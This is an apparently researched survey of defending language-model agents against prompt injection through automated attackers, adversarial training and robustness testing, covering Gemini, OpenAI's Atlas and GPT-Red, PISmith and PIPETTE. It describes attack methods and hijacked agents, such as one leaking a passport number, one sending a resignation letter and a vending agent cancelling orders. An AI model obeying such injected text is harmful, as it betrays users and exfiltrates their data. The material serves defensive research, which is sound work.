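In a typical test, the user's conversation contains a passport number, and the user asks Gemini to summarise the latest email. The attacker wrote that email without knowing the number or the rest of the conversation. The attack succeeds only if Gemini calls the right function and sends the correct number to the attacker. One email has to work across many conversations, so the searches tested each draft on a varied batch.

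Three searches produced the strongest attacks:

- TAP has a language model propose variations, and keeps those that bring Gemini's output closest to the desired function call.
- Actor–critic has one model write attacks while another suggests improvements, using Gemini's estimated probability of complying.
- Beam search adds random pieces of text and keeps those that raise that probability.

A language model then used the successful attacks as examples and wrote thousands more, in many styles and settings.

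Fine-tuning also required a correct response to each attack. Shi and colleagues added a warning to the prompt that told Gemini not to reveal private information, which made it resist attacks more often. They kept the replies in which it ignored the injected instructions and completed the user's request. Fine-tuning on these replies teaches the model to behave as if the warning were there. They also applied reinforcement learning, which does not need a written answer for each attack.

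Training included email functions but left out calendar functions. The table gives the success rates of new attacks, each optimised against the model under test.

| Attack | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor–critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

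Attack success rates fell by about 47 percentage points on average. The model became very resistant to attacks using random text, but attacks in ordinary language often still worked, especially through the function left out of training. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater general ability made it easier to attack in ordinary language, since a model that follows instructions better may also follow malicious ones better. The two models differ in more than their adversarial training, so the table does not isolate the effect of that training.

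Gemini 2.5 looked much more robust against stored attacks than against new ones. Shi and colleagues ran 1,799 prompts with attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0, using tools that were not in the adversarial training data. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The researchers write that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness without the new attacks.

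A warning in the prompt helped more than the training did in the hardest case, TAP attacks in the calendar test. TAP succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 with the warning, 94.6% against Gemini 2.5 without it and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5 with it. But the warning can stop the model from sharing information when the user wants it to. Adversarial training seems to have avoided that kind of drawback, since Shi and colleagues report no noticeable loss of general ability.

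### OpenAI's loop for a browser agent

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar loop with a trained attacker. Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can click and type for the user, and any page the agent visits may contain hostile text.

OpenAI trained the attacker with reinforcement learning, partly because success may come only after a long series of actions. Stronger language models should also make stronger attackers, and more computation allows a longer search. Before submitting an attack, the attacker can send drafts to a simulator. The simulator shows how the agent would respond, including private reasoning that outside attackers cannot see. This gives the attacker far more to learn from than a single success or failure.

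In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in the user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent followed the email's instructions and sent the user's boss a resignation letter instead. OpenAI trained an updated agent on newly found attacks, giving priority to those the current agent failed to resist, and released it to all Atlas users. It also used the attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model. The post explains how the loop works but gives no success rates, so readers can't tell how much more robust the agent became.

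### GPT-Red: one attacker, many defenders

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, extends this approach to many kinds of agent. Wallace and colleagues started it from GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, and trained it with about as much computation as the company spends on reinforcement learning for a recent production model. Each training example goes as follows:

1. Choose a task, a defender, a goal for the attacker and a place for the attack, such as one search result.
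2. Let the attacker test drafts on the defender and revise them before it submits one.
3. Check that the attack obeys the restrictions. An invalid attack earns nothing.
4. Insert the attack and let the defender continue its task.
5. Reward both models according to the outcome and update them.

The attacker usually sees the user's latest message and the original content it may edit. It can query the defender a limited number of times but does not have the defender's parameters. In a test with an untrained attacker, revising one attack over several queries succeeded more often than using the same number of queries on independent attempts. Feedback from the queries should also help with the problem of rare successes, because the attacker can improve a failed draft before it receives its final reward.

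When trained against only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of attacks. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained one attacker against several defenders, the reverse of ensemble adversarial training. Each defender was robust to different attacks, so the attacker had to look for each one's weaknesses. In an experiment with nine fixed defenders, attacks found against one often failed on the others.

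Wallace and colleagues also compared self-play, in which the attacker keeps learning, with training against fixed attackers. Self-play made the defender robust faster and left it more robust in the end. Fixed attackers helped less, even when they could query the defender and revise their attacks.

The check in step 3 serves a similar purpose to checking the labels of generated images. An attacker that could rewrite the whole web page might make the user's task impossible, and the defender would learn nothing useful from failing. Automatic scoring can still go wrong. In one test, the rules banned unusual symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The scoring program counted the reply as a violation. Training on such a case penalises the defender for a reasonable answer, much as a mislabelled image would.

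OpenAI does not release GPT-Red, because a model trained to attack would be useful to real attackers. Keeping the attack model private is an advantage over Self-RedTeam, where the defending model has also practised writing attacks.

### How well GPT-Red attacks

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios the model had not trained on, taken from a 2025 public competition in indirect prompt injection. According to OpenAI's announcement *GPT-Red* (2026), the model found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers.

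Part of this lead comes from being able to test drafts. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, without special training as an attacker, did about as well as the people when it had to write a single attack without querying the defender, and much better when it could query the defender. GPT-Red did better still. Wallace and colleagues also point out that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

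GPT-Red also attacked a real agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item and sell it for the same price, and cancel another customer's order. On ten tasks that required stealing data from a coding agent, it did about as well as GPT-5.5 on the easy ones but kept making progress on harder ones after GPT-5.5 stalled.

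### How well GPT-5.6 resists

OpenAI added GPT-Red's attacks to the reinforcement learning that produced GPT-5.6. GPT-Red had finished training by then, so it did not keep adapting to GPT-5.6. OpenAI had trained its models on attacks from GPT-Red's weaker precursors since GPT-5.2, or since GPT-5.3 according to the announcement.

The table shows the developer's own figures for how often attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6. In a direct prompt injection, the hostile text comes in a user or developer message that conflicts with higher-priority instructions.

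| Test attacks | Success rate | Relation to training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% | Same attacker |
| Text that imitates the defender's own reasoning | 4.1% | Attacker from an earlier run |
| GPT-Red's attacks in the competition scenarios | Under 4% | Same attacker, new scenarios |
| Human attacks from the competition | 0% | Made against older models |
| Strongest GPT-Red attacks, and new datasets and domains | 11% to just under 50% | Kept out of training |

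The 0.05% figure, about one success in 2,000 attempts, measures resistance to the attacker that supplied the training data. Hu and Tan's malware detector had a perfect score on the same kind of test, then failed after the generator retrained. GPT-5.6 may do much better than that detector, but testing this would require training an attacker further against GPT-5.6.

The competition scenarios are a more demanding test, because GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks. Success rates fell with each model from GPT-5.3 onwards. Wallace and colleagues note that real attackers would probably succeed less often, because the test left out safeguards that surround the deployed model. The human attacks are weaker evidence, for the same reason that stored attacks were misleading for Gemini.

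For the last row, Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also excluded some datasets and all coding-agent tasks from training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests and 89% in the best. Some of the remaining failures are scoring errors, but the gap between these results and 0.05% suggests that the model's resistance depends a good deal on how closely an attack resembles the training data.

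Some improvements over earlier models are very large. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, while GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2%. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of the model, failed one-sixth as often on OpenAI's hardest direct-injection benchmark as the company's best production model from four months earlier. That ratio does not show how often Sol still fails. OpenAI also tested for excessive refusals and says that the model's ordinary abilities did not suffer, which is the aim of the second reward.

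GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, attacks in images and multi-turn conversations, so its results are less informative about those. OpenAI reports in GPT-5.6's system card that it used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests. OpenAI also says that automated red teaming will continue while the model is in use.

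## Cycles and repetition in generated attacks

A developer can keep generating new attacks and still gain little protection from them. One cause is cycling, where the defence loses its resistance to one attack while learning to resist another, and the attacker goes back to the first. The other is repetition, where the attacker keeps producing versions of an attack that the defence already resists. Both can happen in a game with only two attacks and two defences.

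### A two-by-two game

These are the defender's error rates for each pairing.

| | Attack A1 | Attack A2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence D1 | 10% | 60% |
| Defence D2 | 50% | 20% |

Suppose the defender starts with D1. The attacker chooses A2, which succeeds 60% of the time. The defender retrains to D2, cutting the error to 20%. The attacker then switches to A1, which raises the error to 50%, and the defender returns to D1, cutting it to 10%. This cycle repeats indefinitely, even though each move is the best reply to the opponent's last one. A developer who measures error only after retraining sees 20%, 10%, 20%, 10% and may think the defence is working.

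In the same game, repetition can hide a weakness in the defender. If the attacker finds A1 first and never tries anything else, the defender settles on D1 and measures an error of 10%, even though A2 would succeed against D1 60% of the time.

The defender can do better by choosing at random. If it uses D1 with probability $p$, its expected error is

$$0.1p + 0.5(1-p)\ \text{ under A1} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.6p + 0.2(1-p)\ \text{ under A2}.$$

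The two are equal, at 35%, when $p = 0.375$. The better single defence, D2, has a worst case of 50%. No other mixture beats 35%, because an attacker who picks A1 and A2 with equal probability gets 35% against either defence. These two random choices form a mixed Nash equilibrium. The game has no pure equilibrium, meaning one without random choices.

The 35% success rate holds only if the attacker has to commit to an attack before learning which defence it will face. The rate is also per attempt, so if the outcomes of three attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 73% of the time.

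### Alternating training on a linear classifier

In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022), Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues proved that adversarial training can behave like this even for a linear classifier with two classes. In their model, each feature has an average of $\mu$ in one class and $-\mu$ in the other. A feature is non-robust if $|\mu| \le \varepsilon$, because the attacker can then shift each class's average to zero or past it. In each round, the attacker finds the worst perturbation for the current classifier, and the defender then finds the best classifier for the attacked data.

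Suppose a feature has mean $\mu = 0.01$ in the positive class, the attacker can shift it by up to 0.02, and the classifier gives it a positive weight. The attacker shifts it by 0.02 against the label, so its mean in the positive class becomes −0.01. The best classifier on the attacked data then gives the feature a negative weight. The attacker now shifts it the other way, its mean becomes 0.03, and the weight turns positive again. Balcan and colleagues proved that with enough such features and a strong enough penalty on large weights, the classifier never converges.

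Unlike the two-by-two game, this game has a pure equilibrium. The attacker shifts the feature by only 0.01, which makes its average zero in both classes, so the classifier gives the feature zero weight. At zero weight, no change to the feature affects the loss, so the attacker has no reason to change its shift. Alternating training does not reach this equilibrium because its attacker always uses the whole budget.

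In an experiment by Balcan and colleagues on artificial data, one robust feature matched the label 70% of the time, and about 2,000 weak features were non-robust. Alternating training produced a classifier with 100% accuracy on clean data and 0% under attack. They also trained a classifier directly on the formula for the worst-case loss, which exists for linear models and lets the attack change along with the weights. Its accuracy was 70% both on clean data and under attack, as expected from a classifier that relies on the robust feature.

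The proof assumes that the features are independent within each class and that both sides find an exact best reply at every turn. The second assumption matters a lot in practice. Balcan and colleagues trained a classifier to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and varied how many gradient steps it took between attacks. With one step, alternating training was about as robust as the direct method. With two steps, its robust accuracy was about 10% lower than with one, and with three it was almost 20% lower. PGD training generates new attacks for every update, so it is probably less prone to this cycling than retraining in long rounds, where the model gets much closer to an exact best reply.

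Nobody has proved this for deep networks. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) points out that earlier work on the equilibria of adversarial training covers only toy models such as linear ones and does not treat training as a game that changes over time.

### Choosing a classifier at random

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, reached a different conclusion about pure equilibria by slightly penalising the attacker for every input it alters, or for the size of the change. The attacker therefore moves only inputs close enough to the decision boundary to cross it. The best defence against that attack changes the labels in the strip next to the boundary, and a different attack then becomes best. Pinot and colleagues proved that this two-class game has no pure equilibrium. Without the penalty, a trivial one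 can exist, in which the attacker pushes every input towards the boundary and the defender can do nothing about it.

They also proved that a random mixture can always improve on a single classifier. The defender takes the classifier, works out the best attack on it, and adds the classifier that does best against that attack. For each input, the system picks one of the two at random, and it must pick the original with a probability of more than one half. The ensembles described earlier instead combine all their members' answers. The proof assumes that the attacker does not randomise, so it does not show that the game has a mixed equilibrium.

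One defense tested on CIFAR-10 used a PGD-trained network with probability 0.8 and a second network, trained on attacks against the first, with probability 0.2. Its reported accuracy was 55% under a 100-step PGD attack adapted to the pair, compared with 42% for a single PGD-trained network. Its clean accuracy was 80%, compared with 83% for the single network.

The 55% is almost certainly too high. An attacker could ignore the second network and run the ordinary attack on the first. If the first is as robust as the network trained alone, it would keep 42% accuracy, and the pair's accuracy would be at most 0.8 × 42% + 20% = 53.6%, even if the second network never made a mistake. The adapted attack was therefore weaker than this simple one. By the same calculation, accuracy under the largest optimisation-based attack should be at most 48%, but the reported figure is 53%.

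In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) let both the attacker and the defender randomise. They proved that if the loss is bounded and meets a mild continuity condition, as the error rate of an ordinary neural network does, the game has approximate equilibria as close to exact as one likes. If the defender chooses from a finite set of classifiers, an exact equilibrium exists.

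Their example uses points on a line. All negative examples are at 0, half of the positive ones are at −1 and half are at +1, and the attacker can move each point by up to 1. One classifier labels only points below −0.5 as positive, and the other labels only points above 0.5 as positive. Each has an error rate of 25% without an attack and 100% with one. Choosing between them with equal probability lowers the error under attack to 75%, because the attacker must move a negative example either left or right, and only one of the classifiers misclassifies it after each move.

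Meunier and colleagues find good probabilities for a given set of classifiers by repeatedly attacking the current mixture and shifting probability away from the classifiers with the highest loss. In the two-by-two game, an equal mixture has its highest error, 40%, under A2. D2 has lower error under A2, so its probability increases. The method provably approaches the best mixture, but only if the developer can find a nearly optimal attack at every step, which is usually infeasible.

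For CIFAR-10, Meunier and colleagues therefore used PGD and trained both the networks and the probabilities. The mixtures were just over 1% more accurate under attack than a single PGD-trained network, with no loss of accuracy on clean images. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times with four. They kept the better of two runs for each set-up and warn that it is hard to draw precise conclusions. So far, the measured benefit of randomising is small relative to the extra training time.

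### Stored attacks and groups of opponents

Developers can get part of the benefit of a mixture by keeping old attacks and defenders. Game theorists call the idea fictitious play, where each side responds to all of the opponent's past moves, not just the latest. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that when both sides play this way in a finite game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the long-run frequencies of their moves approach an equilibrium.

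Replaying stored attacks does this for the defender. If the store holds equal amounts of A1 and A2, D1 and D2 both average 35% error on it, so the defender gains nothing by switching between them. Training a neural network may also produce a compromise that the two-by-two game does not include, as it did in PubDef, where a single network beat the best random choice among four specialised ones.

Keeping old defenders has the same effect on the attacker. An attacker that must beat three copies of D1 and five of D2 faces the 0.375 mixture, and it gains little from an attack that works on only one of the two. GPT-Red's attacker trained against several defenders at once. Pinot and colleagues considered full fictitious play impractical for image classifiers because it takes too much computation, so developers usually keep only a sample of past models.

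A store of past attacks protects only against attacks that have already been found. KataGo kept beating the attackers from earlier rounds, so it was not cycling, but it still lost to the ninth attacker. If an attacker stops exploring, the store fills with copies of the same attacks.

### Why a trained attacker repeats itself

Mode collapse occurs when a generator repeats a few successful outputs and stops exploring others. Jang and colleagues tried to prevent this in image attacks by rewarding varied perturbations. Language models trained by reinforcement learning to attack are also prone to it, and *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) explains how it happens when the defence is strong.

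Early in training, nearly every attack fails. When one succeeds, the update makes its wording more likely, so the next batch contains more attacks like it and fewer alternatives. The attacker's entropy, which measures how varied its word choices are, falls with each such update. Eventually the attacks in a batch are nearly identical and all earn the same reward, so the attacker stops learning, possibly before it has found a widely effective method.

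PISmith adds a bonus for entropy whenever entropy drops below a set level. The size of the bonus depends on $\bar r$, the share of recent attacks that succeeded:

$$\beta(\bar r) = \beta_{\text{base}} + (\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\text{base}})\,\max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{\tau-\bar r}{\tau}\Big).$$

The bonus is largest when no attack succeeds and shrinks to its base value once the success rate reaches the threshold $\tau$. PISmith also gives rare successes up to five times their usual weight in the update, so that the many failures do not dominate it.

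This helps an attacker find its first successes but does much less to keep it searching afterwards, because the bonus shrinks as soon as an attack works. That suits Yin and colleagues, who wanted to test whether defences can be broken. A developer who wants training data also needs the second and third approaches.

### More attacks but weaker protection

In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more successful attacker supplies better training data. They compared PISmith with RL-Hammer, an earlier prompt-injection attacker that also learns by reinforcement. They ran both against undefended models on 560 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, and stored every injection that worked. They then trained the models on each attacker's collection, either by reinforcement learning or by supervised fine-tuning on correct behaviour.

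They then tested the trained models on 40 combinations from a different benchmark, using three attacks that were not used to produce the training data. One used fixed texts that imitate the formatting of a chat. The other two made up to about 250 attempts per task to find a working injection. The table gives the success rate of whichever attack did best. The last column is for PIPETTE's own attacker, which earns an extra reward for new techniques.

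| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |
| *Attacks collected on Qwen3-4B* | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| *Attacks collected on Llama-3.1-8B* | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |

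On Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 69% of the training combinations at least once, compared with 33% for RL-Hammer. Yet the model trained with reinforcement learning on PISmith's larger collection of attacks was hijacked far more often than the one trained on RL-Hammer's. PISmith's data also gave the worse result in both Llama setups.

With 40 test cases, each case accounts for 2.5 percentage points. The two Llama differences are therefore only one case and two cases, and the exception, supervised training on Qwen3-4B, is a difference of one case. Only the gap between 27.5% and 47.5% is large, at 11 cases against 19, and even that narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance if one treats the two sets of results as independent. The experiment is good evidence that collecting more successful attacks does not reliably make a model more robust, but weak evidence that PISmith's data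 are worse than RL-Hammer's.

The 40 cases are also harder than average, because He et al. chose ones in which simple fixed attacks had already hijacked the undefended Qwen3-4B. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how often attacks would succeed on ordinary tasks.

### Wording is a poor measure of variety

RL-Hammer's developers had tried rewarding variety, measured by how many words and phrases two injections share or by the distance between their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). According to He and colleagues, the developers found that the attacker earned this reward by changing capital letters, rephrasing sentences or putting irrelevant text in front, while using the same technique as before.

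Suppose one injection claims that the user's search is finished and then asks for a bank transfer, while another claims that the calendar is up to date and then asks the agent to forward a report. They share few words, because the names, accounts and tasks differ, but both pretend that the user's job is done. A model that learns to check whether the job is done would resist both. A third injection might ask for the same bank transfer by disguising it as an item on the agent's to-do list. It may look much like the first, but it needs a different defence.

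Quality-diversity search avoids this by sorting attacks into categories. Samvelyan and colleagues applied it to hostile prompts in *Rainbow Teaming* (2024), using a grid whose cells each combine a kind of harm with a style of attack. The search changes an existing prompt to fit a chosen cell and keeps the result if it works better than the prompt already there. Rewordings of one attack fall into the same cell, so the search has to find other kinds of attack to fill the rest. One of the two searches He and colleagues used for testing uses a similar grid. But someone has to choose the categories in advance, so a technique nobody thought of has no cell of its own.

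### Rewarding new techniques

PIPETTE learns its categories from the attacks themselves:

1. A language model reads each successful injection and describes how it diverts the agent, leaving out details of the task. One injection may use several techniques.
2. An embedding model turns each description into a vector $\mathbf{x}_j$. PIPETTE then looks for 32 basic techniques from which it can rebuild all the descriptions, using only a few for each.
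3. For a new injection, PIPETTE finds the known techniques that best match its description. Another language model rates from 1 to 5 how fully they explain it. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, this is the explainability score (ES).

The second step is called sparse dictionary learning and solves

$$\min_{\mathbf{D},\,\mathbf{\Gamma}}\ \tfrac12\,\|\mathbf{X}-\mathbf{D}\mathbf{\Gamma}\|_F^2+\alpha\,\|\mathbf{\Gamma}\|_{1,1}.$$

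The columns of $\mathbf{X}$ are the description vectors, the columns of $\mathbf{D}$ are the basic techniques, and $\mathbf{\Gamma}$ gives the amount of each technique in each description. The first term penalises poor reconstructions, and the second penalises using many techniques at once.

The attacker's extra reward is

$$r_{\text{cov}} = \text{success}\times(1-\text{ES}),$$

where success is 1 or 0. A working injection with an ES of 0.75 earns 0.25, and one that the known techniques do not explain at all earns 1. A failed injection earns nothing, so the attacker cannot profit from writing nonsense that matches no technique.

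PIPETTE rebuilds its list of techniques every 25 training steps, adding descriptions of injections with an ES below 0.5 and keeping the earlier descriptions. Without the updates, the attacker could find one new technique and repeat it for the rest of training. Without the earlier descriptions, the attacker could cycle within its own training, returning to an old technique and earning the reward again.

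He and colleagues used the same score to check for repetition. They listed the techniques in each attacker's successes up to a given point, then measured how well the list explained the chat-imitating attacks used in testing. RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama. PISmith's score stagnated or fell after about the first 50 steps. PIPETTE's score later reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama.

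Adding attacks to a collection cannot reduce the number of techniques it contains, so the fall in PISmith's score shows that ES does not measure coverage alone. He et al. suggest that repeated techniques crowd rare ones out of the reconstruction. They acknowledge that they have not checked the language model's ratings against human judgement.

### How much the new techniques helped

Training on PIPETTE's attacks gave the lowest attack success rate in all four set-ups. The rate was 7.5 to 15 percentage points (three to six test cases) lower than with the better of the other two collections. This consistency makes the result less likely to be due to chance than the difference between PISmith and RL-Hammer.

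It is less certain that variety caused the improvement, because PIPETTE also collected the most attacks on both models. Training on equal-sized samples from the three collections would separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. He and colleagues say they have not shown that low coverage is the only cause of the differences in robustness.

Some of the low attack success rates also came from models that had become worse at ordinary tasks, since an agent that often fails to carry out its user's instructions may also fail to carry out an attacker's. Llama completed 40% of ordinary tasks before training, but only 15% after supervised training on RL-Hammer's attacks, 16% with PISmith's and 30% with PIPETTE's.

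PIPETTE's full method therefore changes the defender's training as well. The model learns to check whether the content it has just read contains instructions, and whether each planned action serves the user's request. It also receives a reward for each token $y_j$ (a word or part of a word) that it writes:

$$r_{\text{tok}}(y_j)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid \text{told to ignore the injection})}{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid \text{told to follow it})}.$$

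The reward for a token is positive if the model would be more likely to write that token when warned about the injection than when told to obey the injection. Unlike a single reward at the end, these rewards identify which part of a long series of actions went wrong. With the full method, Llama completed 41% of ordinary tasks and Qwen3-4B 65%, slightly more than before training.

He and colleagues also applied PIPETTE to two larger models. The stronger of the two searches hijacked the undefended Qwen3.6-27B in 70% of the 40 cases, a version defended with the existing method SecOPD in 30%, and the PIPETTE version in 5%. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, PIPETTE reduced the rate from 92.5% to 10%. The searches used a small attacker model with 4 billion parameters and had no instructions about how PIPETTE works, so a stronger attacker might do better.

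PIPETTE attacks only the original model and then trains the defender once, so these experiments do not test whether the attacker and defender would cycle. A second round could reveal weaknesses that the training created. He and colleagues expect a second round to be hard to start, because a new attacker might succeed too rarely against the trained model to learn anything.

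## Testing a defence with attacks it was not trained on

A model may resist the attacker it trained against without being robust in general. GPT-5.6, for example, did much worse against the attacks that OpenAI had kept out of its training. A useful test therefore exposes the finished model to attacks that its training did not cover.

### A test procedure

1. Freeze the whole system, including any filter or image-cleaning step in front of the model.
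2. Build an attack for that system. If a generator or attacker model supplied the training data, train it further against the frozen defence, or train a new one.
3. Add source models and kinds of attack that played no part in training or in choosing the settings.
4. Run multi-step attacks from several random starting points, and also attacks that use no gradients.
5. Increase the number of steps, restarts and queries until the success rate stops rising.
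6. Count an input as a failure if any attack changes the answer, and report performance on ordinary inputs alongside the result.

Hu and Tan found that a retrained generator can evade a defence that stops the old one, so testing should include retraining the attacker. It should also include longer attacks, because a short one can make a defence look stronger than it is, as it did for Baytaş and Deb's classifier.

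A tester needs both transferred attacks and query attacks, because a change that strengthens a defence against one can weaken it against the other. Zimmer and Karame found this when they varied the learning rate.

Thorough testing takes less computation than training. A 100-step attack with 10 restarts on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images needs 10 million gradient computations. Training on the 50,000 training images for 100 epochs with a 10-step attack needs 55 million.

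Some defences contain a step with no usable gradient, so the tester has to adapt the attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* gives a method for this. Suppose a system cleans the image with $g$ before passing it to the classifier $f$, and cleaning changes the image very little. The attacker runs the real system forwards, but computes the gradient as if $g$ did nothing:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

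The general version of the attack uses a smooth approximation in place of any layer without a useful gradient, but only on the backward pass. If the defence is randomised, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.

One defence this method broke is thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, so the attacker has no gradient to follow. The encoding alone seemed to give 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks that changed each pixel by at most about 8/255, but the adapted attack reduced this to 0%.

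### Signs of gradient masking

Thermometer encoding was one of nine defences in the same study. All nine came from a 2018 machine-learning conference and were presented as robust to white-box attacks, without a formal certificate. Seven of them masked their gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. PGD training was one of the two defences that did not mask their gradients, and it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

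Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, who ran the study, list four signs of masking:

- **One-step attacks do more damage than multi-step attacks.** A multi-step attack should be stronger, so it has probably got stuck.
- **Black-box attacks do more damage than white-box attacks.** A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so the white-box attack is missing something.
- **An attack with no budget limit does not always succeed.** With no limit, the attacker could replace the picture altogether.
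- **Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.** They suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget.

If a share $p$ of the points within the budget fool the model, $n$ random samples include at least one of them with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. For $p$ = 1 in 100,000 and $n$ = 100,000, this probability is 63%. Random sampling can therefore miss rare weaknesses, but if it finds a point that fools the model when PGD fails to, the gradient is a poor guide to where such points are.

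Every masking defence the three researchers knew of showed at least one of these signs, but they warn that the list may be incomplete. Tramèr and Boneh's MNIST network showed the second sign, since attacks without gradients did the most damage. *Auto-ART* automates this check and sets a threshold of 15 percentage points for the gap between white-box and black-box results. A smaller gap could still indicate masking.

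### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Testers used to choose their own attack settings, and a poor choice could make a defence look strong. AutoAttack avoids this with a fixed set of four attacks:

- a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size and raises the usual loss;
- the same search with a different loss, aimed at particular wrong labels;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer;
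- Square, the query attack that defeated PubDef.

An image counts as correctly classified only if it survives all four.

The second loss deals with a simple form of masking. In its basic version, with $z$ for the network's raw scores, $y$ for the correct label, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ for the highest and third-highest scores, it is

$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}.$$

Suppose the scores are 8, 3 and 1, and the first label is correct. The usual loss is 0.008 and this loss is −0.71. Multiplying every score by ten changes none of the network's answers, but it shrinks the usual loss to about $2\times10^{-22}$, and rounding can then wipe out much of its gradient. This loss stays at −0.71.

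*RobustBench* is a public ranking of defended image classifiers that tests them with AutoAttack. Because developers could tune their defences to a fixed test, it also invites outside researchers to submit stronger attacks and lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each defence. These are some of its entries for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255.

| Rank | Defence | Clean | AutoAttack | Strongest known attack |
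|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large network, 300 million synthetic images | 93.7% | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| 2 | The same network with MeanSparse | 93.6% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| 16 | Neural ODE block added to a defended network | 93.7% | 71.3% | 64.2% |
| 43 | LAS-AT | 85.7% | 57.6% | 57.6% |
| 79 | PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.1% | 44.0% | 44.0% |
| 90 | Generator rewarded for variety (Jang and colleagues) | 78.9% | 35.0% | 35.0% |

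The entry in 16th place shows why AutoAttack is not enough. It added a new component to a network that already had 66.6% robust accuracy, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.3%. Attacks transferred from the original network then reduced that to 64.2%, so the new component seems to have made the network slightly less robust.

MeanSparse, an operator that developers add after training, has a similar problem. It raised AutoAttack accuracy for two CIFAR-10 networks and, according to RobustBench, one CIFAR-100 network. In all three cases, an adapted attack brought accuracy below that of the network without MeanSparse.

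### What produced the best results

The top-ranked CIFAR-10 network comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Its robust accuracy is about 30 points higher than that of the 2017 PGD-trained network. Both networks were trained on multi-step attacks computed on the network being trained, but the newer one is larger and was trained on far more images.

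Most of those images are synthetic. A generative model produces pictures of cats, ships and so on, and the developer labels them and attacks them with PGD during training, just like real images. Because the generator does not search for the classifier's mistakes, it avoids the concentration of wrong labels that such a search can cause. The next table compares entries that all use the WideResNet-70-16 network design.

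| Images added to the CIFAR-10 training set | Clean | Strongest known attack |
|---|---|---|
| None (2020) | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| Real images (2020) | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 100 million synthetic images (2021) | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 50 million synthetic images from a better generator (2023) | 93.3% | 70.7% |

The first two rows come from the same paper, so they are the best evidence that extra images help. Other parts of the training changed in the later rows, but half as many images from a better generator gave a higher score, which suggests that the quality of the generator also matters. Extra images can also make up for a smaller network. With 100 million synthetic images, a much smaller PreActResNet-18 reached 58.5%, slightly more than the large network reached without synthetic images.

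Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted formulas that predict robustness from network size and the number and quality of images. According to these formulas, CIFAR-10 robustness will level off near 90%, even with far more computation. Part of the remaining 10% comes from attacked images that people misclassify too.

The highest figure for ImageNet comes from AdvXL, the training method in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024). It was used to train a network with a billion parameters on data that included over a billion captioned images from the web. On a subset of 5,000 test images, the network classified 83.9% of clean images correctly and 71.0% under ℓ∞ AutoAttack at 4/255. Its results against ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks are more informative, because it had trained only on ℓ∞ attacks. It reached 70.4% against ℓ2 attacks and 46.7% against ℓ1 attacks, both about 13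 to 14 points above the previous best.

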